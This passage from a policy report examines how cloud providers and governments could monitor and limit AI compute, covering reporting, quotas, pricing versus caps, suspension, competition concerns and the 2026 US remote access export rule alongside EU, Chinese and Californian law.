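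Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what such pooling would cost. It would also give the regulator sensitive information about companies that had done nothing wrong, such as how quickly each was preparing its next model. If providers exchanged the information directly, they could violate antitrust law, and Egan and Heim ask the US government to publish guidance on what providers may share. Foreign customers add another difficulty, because European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. For customers in allied countries, Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider report to the customer's own government, which would pass on some of the information.

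Resale creates a different gap, as when Microsoft resells neocloud capacity. The company that runs the chips may know only the reseller, and its billing records for a block of 5,000 chips look much the same whether the reseller has one customer or two hundred.

Ownership checks would address this if they covered everyone in the chain. Banks already trace the "beneficial owner" of a risky client, the person or company that ultimately controls it, and sometimes commission intelligence reports. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required foreign resellers of American cloud services to identify their customers as well. A provider could also require each reseller to report usage by customer. It could then check that the total matches the chip-hours it supplied, but it couldn't be sure that the reseller had divided them truthfully among its customers.

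These checks take time, and the burden is greatest for small resellers and for honest customers with complicated ownership. Company registers differ from country to country, and AI has made it easier to forge convincing documents. Heim and colleagues answer that providers can examine frontier-scale customers thoroughly because there are few of them. This is persuasive for direct customers but less so for a reseller with many small clients, because someone has to look at all of them to find out whether several share an owner.

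The third gap comes from changes in how developers build models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring system rates the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the better ones. Much of the compute goes into producing the attempts, which is the same kind of work as answering users' questions (inference). Developers can also get better answers from a finished model without further training by letting it compute for longer on each question. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules, and that classifiers work only while the two look different.

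The 2026 experiments don't settle how serious this is. Rahman and Tajdari's list of ordinary training runs has no category for reinforcement learning, and Gargiulo and Kulp recorded only more conventional kinds of training. The high accuracy in these experiments may not carry over to a laboratory that spends much of its compute on reinforcement learning.

Regulators, providers and developers could help by agreeing in advance whether a model's attempts during reinforcement learning count towards the threshold, which number formats to assume and how to measure utilisation. They could also count every operation a customer performs, to avoid classifying them by purpose.

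If the regulator counts all computation, a company that trains nothing and only runs a popular chatbot on 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 operations within weeks. The regulator would have to examine many such companies or set the threshold so high that it missed some large training runs. A narrower definition would spare these companies, but the regulator would again have to tell one kind of work from another. Either way, someone would have to revise the method regularly as chips and training techniques change.

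### Privacy and the US Constitution

Customers may object even if nobody reads their files, because a competitor can use metadata to tell when a laboratory has started a large run and how much it is spending. Detailed physical measurements can reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that researchers have used such signals to work out the structure of AI models and even their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. An inspector could lower the risk by recording less, since Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked nearly as well with only one in every 256 measurements.

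Providers could limit the intrusion by contacting the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, an option that Heim and colleagues mention. This conflicts with pooled reporting. When a customer divides its work among several providers, none of them has grounds for suspicion, and only routine reports on all customers above a certain size would reveal that customer's total use.

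The objection is stronger if a government wants to know what a model is for, because providers cannot learn that from metadata. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, argues that forcing American providers to find out could violate the US Constitution in two ways.

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It does not bind a private company that examines customers' files for its own purposes, but courts may treat the company as the government's agent if it searches on the government's behalf. American law requires online companies to report images of child sexual abuse that they find, but does not require them to search for such images. Several appeals courts have held that companies that choose to search are not government agents. A provider that inspected training data only because a statute required it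 would find it much harder to rely on those decisions.

The customer must also have had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu compares encrypted data to the contents of a locked container, which American courts have often protected. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which gives no such protection. The Supreme Court has not decided the question. Lu finds support in the Court's more recent rulings on mobile phones, where it gave weight to how much sensitive information people now store with technology companies.

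The other argument rests on the First Amendment, which stops the government from forcing people to speak as well as from silencing them. Some American courts have treated computer code as expression. Lu reasons that an order to write software that breaks a provider's own encryption would be compelled speech, because it would make the provider contradict its public promises about privacy. This argument is the more contestable of the two, since other scholars hold that code that merely performs a function is not speech. In the best-known dispute on this point, Apple refused in 2016 to write software to unlock a gunman's iPhone, and the case ended without a ruling after the FBI got into the phone by other means.

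The main reply, which Lu largely accepts, is that a government can often do without the content. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect the numbers callers dial, because callers pass those numbers to the telephone company. By the same reasoning, it probably doesn't protect records of how many chips a customer rented and for how long. A duty to report such records would probably survive a First Amendment challenge too, since courts usually let the government require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts if the burden is small.

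These are predictions about what courts would do, and they are most likely to hold for billing records, which providers keep anyway. Readings taken every second because a regulator wants them, or data from an inspector's sensor on the power cable, are less like the records a telephone company keeps in its ordinary business. It is even less clear how courts would treat a classifier's output. Lu sees a problem in making providers judge whether a model could be used for malicious purposes, because that is an opinion. A classifier's finding that a job is probably training is less subjective, but it is an estimate and will sometimes be wrong.

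Lu also concedes that a regulator can do less with less information. Technology might eventually ease this trade-off. Some chips can run encrypted work in a sealed area and produce proof of particular facts about it, so a customer could show how much compute a training run used without revealing the model. In 2024 Heim and colleagues considered such methods promising but untested in everyday use. In the meantime, a government could base its limit on quantities that billing records show, such as chip-hours or the number of chips a customer holds at one time. Such a limit would also restrict some customers who never meant to train a large model.

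## How do prices, quotas and suspensions limit what customers can do?

Cloud providers already limit how many chips each customer can rent, and a government could build on their tools to cap capacity. The evidence on those tools comes from providers' documentation, surveys of rental prices and competition inquiries, which cover ordinary business rather than the enforcement of a compute limit.

### How a customer obtains a large cluster

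A new customer starts with a quota, which limits how much one account may run. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sets default quotas for each region, and any request that would exceed the customer's quota fails. For its main family of AI machines, AWS counts the quota in vCPUs, which are units of ordinary processing power, rather than in AI chips. A machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips uses 192 vCPUs, according to AWS support pages, so a customer wanting 10,000 of these chips on demand would need a quota of 240,000 vCPUs.

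To raise a quota, an AWS customer files a request for each region and describes the intended use. According to AWS's *Service Quotas User Guide*, AWS reviews every request to raise quotas on rented machines, and its support staff may approve, partly approve or refuse it. AWS says approval for start-ups typically takes between 15 minutes and 48 hours, which leaves little time to trace who owns the customer.

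A quota lets a customer rent chips but doesn't guarantee that any are available. In spring 2026, on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of AI chip, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers of compute. SemiAnalysis also arranges some rentals, so it has a stake in the market, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google gave a similar account in late October. All three said they couldn't add capacity as fast as customers signed contracts, and each had more than $560 billion of signed contracts still to fulfil, according to Sean's newsletter comparison, *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (2026).

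Anyone who wants a large cluster therefore needs a contract, usually for at least six months. Smaller laboratories and AI start-ups mostly sign for one to three years. The leading laboratories sign for four or five years and take 50 or 100 megawatts at a time, enough for about 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. SemiAnalysis reports that some smaller customers now also sign for more than four years and pay over 20 per cent in advance. AWS sells shorter, prepaid reservations called Capacity Blocks.

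The price depends heavily on which of these a customer buys. The contract price below comes from SemiAnalysis, the Capacity Block price from IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026), and the on-demand prices from Laurent's *Cloud GPU Rental Prices* (2026). The last column shows the cost of renting 10,000 H100s for 30 days, enough for about 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation.

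| How the customer rents | Price per H100-hour | 10,000 H100s for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $17 million |
| AWS Capacity Block, October 2026 | $5.97 | $43 million |
| AWS on demand, September 2026 | $6.88 | $50 million |
| Google on demand, September 2026 | $11.06 | $80 million |

The $17 million price is only available to a customer who commits to a full year, which costs about $206 million in total. The on-demand figures are list prices, and a customer might not find 10,000 chips at any of those prices.

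Prices have also been rising. The one-year contract price was $1.70 in October 2025. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices that 75 providers post. The median on-demand price of the newest chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, though the chips and providers in the index changed over that period.

### Who gets scarce chips

When demand exceeds supply, providers can raise prices, but they also choose among customers. SemiAnalysis found that sellers could hold out for longer contracts and bigger prepayments, and pick customers whose start and end dates suited their stock of chips. Some of the largest neoclouds had stopped renting out single machines. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left.

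Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had found similar rationing in companies' internal documents. Their report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), quotes an unnamed provider's complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips, and that this encouraged hoarding. According to another document, from 2023, the provider could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed many chips for a short time, because they couldn't commit to long contracts.

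Providers thus ration chips by order size, length of commitment and how much cash a customer can pay in advance. These criteria measure the customer's value to the provider, and providers learn little from them about how the customer will use the chips. They also favour well-funded developers, who are the most likely to cross a training threshold. A government that wanted to restrain frontier training would be asking providers to turn away the customers they now serve first.

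Other people may also use the chips a provider allocates to one customer. SemiAnalysis heard of customers who divided their clusters and sublet the parts.

### A surcharge or a cap?

A government could reduce compute use by making it more expensive or by capping the amount. The economist Martin Weitzman compared the two approaches in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A regulator who knew what compute was worth to every customer could get the same total use with either one. A regulator who doesn't know this has to choose between a surcharge, which fixes the extra cost of each chip-hour but leaves total use uncertain, and a cap, which fixes total use but leaves it uncertain how much customers lose by complying.

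Suppose chip-hours cost $2 each and two customers rent them. At a price of *p* dollars, a well-funded laboratory rents (10 − *p*/2) million hours a month and a start-up rents (5 − *p*) million. Together they use 12 million hours a month, and the government wants to cut this to 9 million. A surcharge of $2 an hour achieves this. But then the laboratory finds a more profitable use for its models and wants 2 million more hours a month at every price.

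| Arrangement | Laboratory (million hours) | Start-up (million hours) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| $2 surcharge | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| $2 surcharge, after the laboratory's demand grows | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| $4 surcharge, after the laboratory's demand grows | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Laboratory capped at 6 million hours, before or after | 6 | 3 | 9 |

The first surcharge cuts the laboratory's use by a ninth and the start-up's by two thirds. After the laboratory's demand grows, the government has to double the surcharge to get back to its target. The higher surcharge drives out the start-up, while the laboratory uses as much as it did before there was any limit.

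The cap limits the laboratory to 6 million hours no matter how many more it wants, but it also creates an incentive to cheat. The laboratory would pay up to $8 for another hour, or $12 after its demand grows, while the start-up's last hour is worth only $2 to it, so both would gain if the start-up secretly sublet its chips to the laboratory. If the government allowed such trades under a ceiling of 9 million hours, total use would stay within the ceiling, but the laboratory would end up with the same share as under the surcharge. To restrain one particular developer, the cap has to apply to that developer and forbid transfers.

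Weitzman also worked out when each kind of control does better. For a harmful activity, his result can be written as:

Δ = σ²(*b* − *h*) / 2*b*²

Here Δ is the expected advantage of a surcharge over a cap. The slope *b* is how fast the value of an extra chip-hour falls as customers use more, *h* is how fast the harm from an extra chip-hour rises, and σ² is the variance in the regulator's estimate of what an extra hour is worth to customers. If every extra hour does the same harm, *h* is zero and the surcharge is better. If the harm rises steeply beyond some point, *h* is larger than *b* and the cap is better, because exceeding the intended usage would do a lot of harm.

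People who fear that models become dangerous above a certain scale therefore have reason to prefer a cap. But nobody has a reliable estimate of *h* for AI, and the formula includes only total compute, not the amount used for any one model.

The present shortage also weakens the case for a surcharge. If customers are queueing at the current price, a small surcharge would shorten the queue but leave every chip busy. SemiAnalysis thinks AI tools return five to ten times their cost, so it describes demand as "relatively inelastic (for now)", meaning that customers cut back little when prices rise. Market data don't prove that demand is inelastic, because it was growing while prices rose. Still, a $2 surcharge on the 30-day cluster priced above would add $14.4 million, or about a thousandth of what Anthropic may pay SpaceX in a year.

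A flat surcharge is easier to administer than a cap on a customer's total compute, because each provider can add it to every bill without knowing who the customer is or what it rents elsewhere. A cap requires someone to combine the records of all the customer's providers. The surcharge would have to be a tax that the provider owes to the government, because a provider that merely raised its own price could return the money as a discount. FTC staff found that some of the discounts providers gave to AI developers they had invested in were much larger than certain advertised discounts.

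### From a query to a closed account

A provider that suspects a customer of exceeding a cap can start by asking for an explanation. For some years, AWS's acceptable use policy has allowed it to investigate suspected violations and required customers to help fix them. Asking takes little effort and doesn't interrupt anyone's work, but it also warns a guilty customer, who may use the time to move elsewhere.

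The provider can then refuse new capacity without any special power, by denying a quota request or declining to sign another contract. This limits developers more during a shortage. By spring 2026 customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September, so a developer refused by one provider might have had to wait months for capacity from another. But the customer keeps the chips it already has, perhaps for the rest of a five-year contract.

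A provider can throttle work in progress by withdrawing some of the machines or limiting their power or network speed. In a typical large training run the machines regularly wait for one another, so slowing a few of them can slow the whole run. AWS's standard customer agreement has long allowed it to suspend access to any part of its services, which seems to cover withdrawing some machines. A customer who has paid in advance for a fixed number of chips could still claim compensation if the provider's suspicion turned out to be wrong.

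Under the same agreement, AWS can suspend a customer completely, as soon as it gives notice, if the customer's use poses a security risk, could expose AWS to liability or breaches the agreement. It can also terminate the contract to comply with the law or, on 30 days' notice, without giving a reason. These grounds suit a limit set by law, because a provider that helps a customer break it may itself be liable. They don't clearly cover a limit that companies agree among themselves, so providers would have to write such a limit into their contracts. The largest laboratories negotiate their own terms, which are mostly secret, and they have good reason to resist a clause that lets a supplier end the contract on 30 days' notice.

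Ending a contract may cost the provider less than it seems. FTC staff describe an internal note in which one provider expected to resell the capacity or use it itself if its AI partner could not pay. Reselling is easier when other customers are waiting.

Suspension can do serious harm to a customer who has done nothing wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 large jobs, suspending every customer the classifier flagged would stop about 30 lawful jobs. Leaving 10,000 H100s idle wastes about $560,000 a day at the one-year contract price. A training run can usually restart from its last saved copy, but if the chips were running a public service, its users would lose access. A flag from the classifier is enough to justify querying the customer, but suspension requires stronger evidence, such as billing records showing that the customer holds more chips than the cap allows.

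### When providers use these powers for themselves

A provider that can refuse or slow down customers can do the same to customers that compete with it. Google supplies Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it. If Google had wide discretion to decide which training runs looked suspicious, it could delay Anthropic's work while its own laboratory carried on.

The FTC staff studied three such relationships. By public accounts, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. In return, the providers received various combinations of equity, a share of revenue, rights to be consulted and promises that the developers would spend much of the money on the providers' cloud services. Anthropic's 2023 contract reportedly committed it to spending $4 billion with AWS over five years. Microsoft was then OpenAI's exclusive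 cloud provider and had built a supercomputer for its sole use.

The staff warned that a provider with a stake in one developer might limit other developers' access to compute. They presented this as a risk to watch and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Their evidence on discounts is incomplete because they did not study what other large customers negotiated privately.

At least one provider had already said publicly that its investments and its customers' spending commitments were separate and handled by separate teams, but FTC staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the two as linked. The FTC's chair, Lina Khan, said in the agency's press release that such partnerships could deprive start-ups of key inputs. Two other commissioners dissented in part from the report (Ferguson 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

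Customers who dislike their terms may find it hard to leave. OpenAI agreed in 2019 to move its work to Microsoft's cloud, and code changes suggest that it was still doing so 17 months later. Developers who have written software for Amazon's Trainium chips have to rewrite part of it to use another company's chips. Providers have also charged customers for moving their data out.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) that competition in cloud services was not working well. It found that fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched provider, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve, and listed exit charges, volume discounts and minimum-spend commitments among the causes. AWS and Microsoft replied that the CMA had disregarded evidence of strong competition in a "dynamic and competitive" market, BTW Media reported. Both nevertheless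 eased their exit charges for British customers in March 2026, according to The Stack. By October the CMA thought they could do more, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026).

The European Commission reached a similar view in June 2026, when it proposed to designate AWS and Microsoft's Azure as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). A gatekeeper is a platform that businesses need to reach their customers, and the designation would bring extra duties towards those businesses. AWS answered that the European market was already competitive, and Microsoft pointed to Google's share of it, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* (2026).

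Competition policy and compute limits conflict over how easily customers should be able to leave a provider. High exit costs help a provider enforce a limit, because customers who can't easily leave have more reason to comply. They also let the provider impose poor terms on customers who have broken no rule. If regulators make it easier to leave, they help customers with bad contracts, but they also help customers trying to escape a limit.

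A government could make favouritism harder by setting the cap itself, as a number of chips or chip-hours, and applying it equally to the providers' own laboratories. A provider has little room to favour anyone when checking billing records against a published number, but much more when judging whose activity looks suspicious. Customers refused or suspended on suspicion would therefore need a quick appeal to someone outside the company.

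## What does the law require of providers now?

In the United States, the main limit is the capacity cap in the BIS remote access rule, and the companies that sell or rent out chips are responsible for most of its enforcement. Elsewhere, AI law imposes duties mostly on developers and few on cloud providers. The American rule is only weeks old, so the only evidence about it is its text and law firms' advice to clients, and nobody yet knows how strictly BIS will apply it.

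### Earlier American rules

American officials first tried to regulate cloud services directly. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities, because foreign hackers were renting American servers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2024 Commerce proposed a single rule to do both.

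The proposal would have covered small companies as well as the largest cloud providers. According to *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), most members of i2Coalition, a trade association for web hosts, data centres and domain registrars, are small or medium-sized. Checking every foreign customer would cost such a company a far larger share of its revenue than it would cost Amazon. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order, removing the basis for the reports on AI training but not for the identity checks.

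Since 17 November 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself is in another country. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (BIS, 2026) confirmed this requirement.

The Biden administration tried to go much further with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Suppliers would have needed a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere in the world, with easier terms for some countries and for small orders. The rule would also have controlled exports of the unpublished weights of the most advanced models. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that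 it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

The Diffusion Rule nevertheless stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies could not be sure which older controls still applied. According to Holland & Knight (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, added to the confusion. That office cannot force BIS to enforce anything, however.

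The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill would let BIS restrict foreign adversaries' use of AI chips and other technology through cloud services. It had not become law by 18 November, according to WilmerHale, and it will lapse unless the Senate passes it before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The administration released the remote access rule through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on 15 November, without waiting for the Senate. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that government departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all.

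### How the remote access rule works

The rule is an end-use control, meaning a supplier needs a licence because of what the recipient will do with the goods. If a company in Taiwan wants to ship servers containing Nvidia chips to a data centre in Norway that rents out computing capacity, for example, whether it needs a licence under this rule depends on how the data centre will use the servers.

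The supplier first has to find out whether the rule covers any of the data centre's customers. According to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), it covers companies headquartered in Macau or in any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, so a Chinese developer can't avoid it by renting through a Norwegian subsidiary.

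The supplier then has to work out how much capacity those customers can use, because it needs a licence if the data centre gives them, or will give them, access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. According to WilmerHale, the count combines the access of all such customers at the site. On that reading, two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would together exceed the threshold, although neither would alone. The preamble is less clear, because it refers to supplying "an entity" in the singular.

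Capacity at several sites counts together if the sites are "linked data centers", meaning that they share resources and workloads as a unified whole. The link can be digital or physical. An operator therefore can't stay under the threshold by putting half the chips in another building and running both halves as one cluster.

A supplier needs the licence only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, which under US export law includes being aware that such use is highly probable. BIS expects the supplier to obtain the data centre's know-your-customer records, including whether anyone from a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls the data centre's customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of the prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. The National Law Review describes this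 as due diligence "two layers deep", because the chip seller has to know its customer's customers.

The data centre's duties continue after the chips arrive. If it bought them for Norwegian customers and later rents more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) treats the change as a "transfer (in-country)", the export-law term for a change in who uses controlled goods, or what they are used for, within one foreign country. The owner or operator then needs a licence, even if another company imported the chips. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that a supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement.

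According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the preamble extends the licence requirement to indirect access, where a data centre's customer comes from an unlisted country but trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. Read literally, the part about providing models could cover a European firm that rents a large cluster and licenses its own model to a client in Shanghai. The data centre would have no record of that client and could find out only by asking the European firm.

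Some data centres were already supplying more than the threshold amount before the rule appeared. BIS gave them 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift. Public comments close on 19 January, which leaves BIS about four weeks to fix such problems before the licence deadline.

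BIS will consider each application case by case, and the licence exceptions available for some other exports don't apply. The only exclusion is for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products and content to users. A Chinese shopping site can rent any amount of capacity for its product suggestions if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS and the system is "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for that purpose. Systems that include generative models don't qualify.

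That exclusion is harder to police than the cap, because billing records can't show whether the chips are ranking videos or running a chatbot. Other metadata might help, but the 2026 experiments on classifying workloads tested whether a job was training. That wouldn't distinguish a chatbot from a recommender, since both run already-trained models. BIS will depend heavily on what customers declare unless data centres inspect the customers' workloads.

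### Licences for five countries

The same rule also now requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS thinks chips sent to these countries are more likely to be diverted to prohibited users. When deciding on licences, BIS will consider the country's own export controls and its cooperation with American enforcement. Holland & Knight list a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions among preapproved companies.

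For the five countries, buyers and users with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. The report must name the parties and their ultimate parents and give the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date, according to the National Law Review. These reports could become something like a register of American companies' chips in those countries.

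The exemption doesn't extend to the cap on remote access. Amazon can have chips sent to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but supplying a Chinese company with more than 12 million TPP from that data centre would require one, just as it would for a Malaysian operator.

### Chips in the United States

The cap does not cover chips in American data centres. The rule requires a licence only to export a chip, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country. A chip that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Virginia has not left the country, so the National Law Review concludes that the rule doesn't cover renting its computing capacity. Under this rule, a Chinese developer could rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia, although sanctions or other laws might still prevent it.

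The unfinished 2024 rule would have covered part of this gap. It would have required the provider in Virginia to identify the Chinese developer and report some large training runs, but not to limit them. If the Remote Access Security Act passed, BIS might be able to require licenses for using American-based chips from abroad.

Regulating foreign data centres first makes some sense, because the American government can already demand records from a company in Virginia, and BIS wrote the rule mainly in response to the growth of data centres in South-East Asia. But if the aim is to deny certain companies a given amount of computing power, those companies can use chips in Virginia just as well as chips in Johor.

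### What 12 million TPP allows

An H100 is rated at 15,832 TPP, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold. With Nvidia's newer chips, it takes 334 B200s or 223 B300s, according to the National Law Review. Under the Diffusion Rule, a company could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold, but that allowance applied to shipments of chips, while the threshold applies to access.

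A developer with 757 H100s, just under the cap, would need about 386 days to reach 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. Training in 8-bit precision would take about half as long. The table compares four arrangements for a Chinese customer using data centres outside the United States, all using H100s at 40 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision.

| Arrangement | Capacity | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP in one model | Over the 12 million TPP cap? |
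|---|---|---|---|
| 757 chips at one site | 11.98 million TPP | 386 days | No |
| 10,000 chips at one site | 158 million TPP | 29 days | Yes |
| 1,000 chips that only run a finished chatbot | 15.8 million TPP | Never | Yes |
| 700 chips at each of ten sites with different owners | 11.1 million TPP per site | 42 days, if one run could use them all efficiently | No, unless the sites count as linked |

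The first two customers do the same amount of training, but suppliers need a licence from the first day to serve the customer with 10,000 chips and never need one to serve the customer with 757. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP per training run would treat these two customers alike, and it would not apply to the chatbot company, which does no training.

The cap therefore slows a developer down without limiting how much it can eventually compute. For the largest models, the delay has nearly the same effect as a limit. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 757 H100s more than ten years, and the model would be obsolete by then. At 10^25 FLOP, the delay is a serious handicap, but a patient developer could tolerate it. A company that wants to fine-tune or copy existing models may need far less compute.

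In return, BIS gets a limit that data centres can check from their billing records. The difficult questions are about ownership and who benefits from the work.

The rule may also miss the fourth arrangement. The threshold applies to what a data centre or a linked group of data centres supplies, and the rule does not appear to add up what one customer rents from unconnected providers. If the customer trained a single model across all ten sites, BIS could argue that the shared workload linked them. But no single provider could see that the workload was shared, and each could truthfully report 700 chips. Running a finished model is even easier to divide, because the ten sites can answer different users' questions without exchanging data. BIS would need to combine the providers' records to close this gap.

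### Does BIS have the power to do this?

BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". A Chinese company already needs a licence to receive advanced chips in Norway, and renting them there gives it much the same capability. BIS can also point out that end-use controls are a normal part of export law. An exporter may need a licence even for ordinary goods if it knows the buyer will use them in a missile.

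The case against the rule relies largely on BIS's earlier position. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing capacity was outside the export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. BIS also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule.

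A supporter could answer that agencies often ask for explicit powers to avoid litigation over powers they already have. Congress's failure to pass the bill also doesn't prove that BIS lacked the power. But it is awkward for an agency to tell Congress that the law has a gap and then regulate as if it didn't.

The objection is weakest when a supplier ships new chips to a data centre that it knows will serve Chinese customers, because there is an export for BIS to license. It is stronger when a foreign operator already has the chips and signs a new customer, because no chips move and BIS has to argue that renting to that customer changes their end use. The requirement on services that predate the rule looks most vulnerable, since even the customer may be the same.

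A court may not settle this soon, because the 2018 statute behind the export rules exempts BIS from most of the ordinary procedures for challenging an agency's decisions. An operator would have to sue on narrower grounds, or wait until BIS accused it of a violation and raise the issue in its defence. In the meantime, a cautious operator has reason to comply, even though a court might later strike the rule down.

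### Were earlier rentals already illegal?

BIS also claims that some of these arrangements have needed a licence since 2023. The control that took effect that November requires a licence to ship advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in a listed country. In the preamble to the new rule, BIS interprets "for" to include shipments to someone else's data centre if such a company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or has remote use of more than half of the computing capacity. Holland & Knight quote BIS as saying that the control "is not, and has never been" limited to companies that receive the chips themselves. BIS advises companies in violation to report themselves.

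One argument for this is that "for an entity" is a wider phrase than "to an entity", and a data centre built to serve one Chinese company could reasonably be described as "for" that company. If the phrase covered only the recipients of the chips, a Chinese company could avoid the control by having a local partner take delivery.

Companies that rented out capacity can reply that nobody told them the rules covered renting. The 2023 text did not expressly mention it, and BIS had not withdrawn its published opinions that computing services were outside the rules. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that when BIS announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, it warned that foreign companies training certain dangerous models for Chinese parties might go on the Entity List "even where no export violation occurs". That wording left open the possibility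 that such work was lawful. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that under guidance issued in May 2026, until further notice, genuine data-centre operators need not stop using the chips they already have if they otherwise follow the export rules.

Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past arrangements "significant but contestable". The complaint about fair notice seems strong even if BIS is right about the word "for", because it is hard to see how an operator in Malaysia could have learned of the 50 per cent test before November 2026.

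The older control will still matter because it has no minimum amount of computing power. A data centre with 500 H100s, all rented to one Chinese company, is well below the new threshold of 12 million TPP but still fails the 50 per cent test. If a data centre has 10,000 H100s and rents 1,000 of them to Chinese companies, it passes the 50 per cent test but exceeds the threshold. Operators therefore have to check both.

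### What the EU, China and American states require

The European Union's AI Act has the best-known compute threshold, but it puts the duties on developers, which it calls "providers". The Act uses that word for a company that develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market. A developer whose general-purpose model took more than 10^25 operations to train must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't require the cloud company that rented out the chips to count those operations or report the customer.

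European cloud companies have other duties, but none that limit compute. The NIS2 Directive requires them to secure their systems and report major security incidents, and the Data Act requires them to help customers switch to a competitor.

China likewise regulates the companies that offer AI services to the public. Its 2023 measures on generative AI make them responsible for the content their models produce, and those that can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment. The measures contain no compute threshold. Chinese data-centre companies need a telecommunications licence, and network operators must assist the police and security services, so the government could probably get customer records from data-centre companies without a special rule on AI.

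American law also requires some Chinese data centres to check their customers. In January 2026, BIS set conditions, published in the Federal Register, for licensing certain chips for sale to China. The recipient, such as a Chinese cloud company, must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The conditions also limit shipments of each product to China and Macau to half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States.

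Of the American states, California came closest to giving cloud providers a role in overseeing training. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill mainly concerned developers of models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train, but it also had a section on anyone operating a large computing cluster. When a customer used enough compute to train such a model, the operator would have had to:

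- identify the customer, its means of payment and its business purpose
- assess whether it intended to train a model covered by the bill
- record the internet addresses it used and the times of access
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to shut down promptly everything the customer was using to train or run models.

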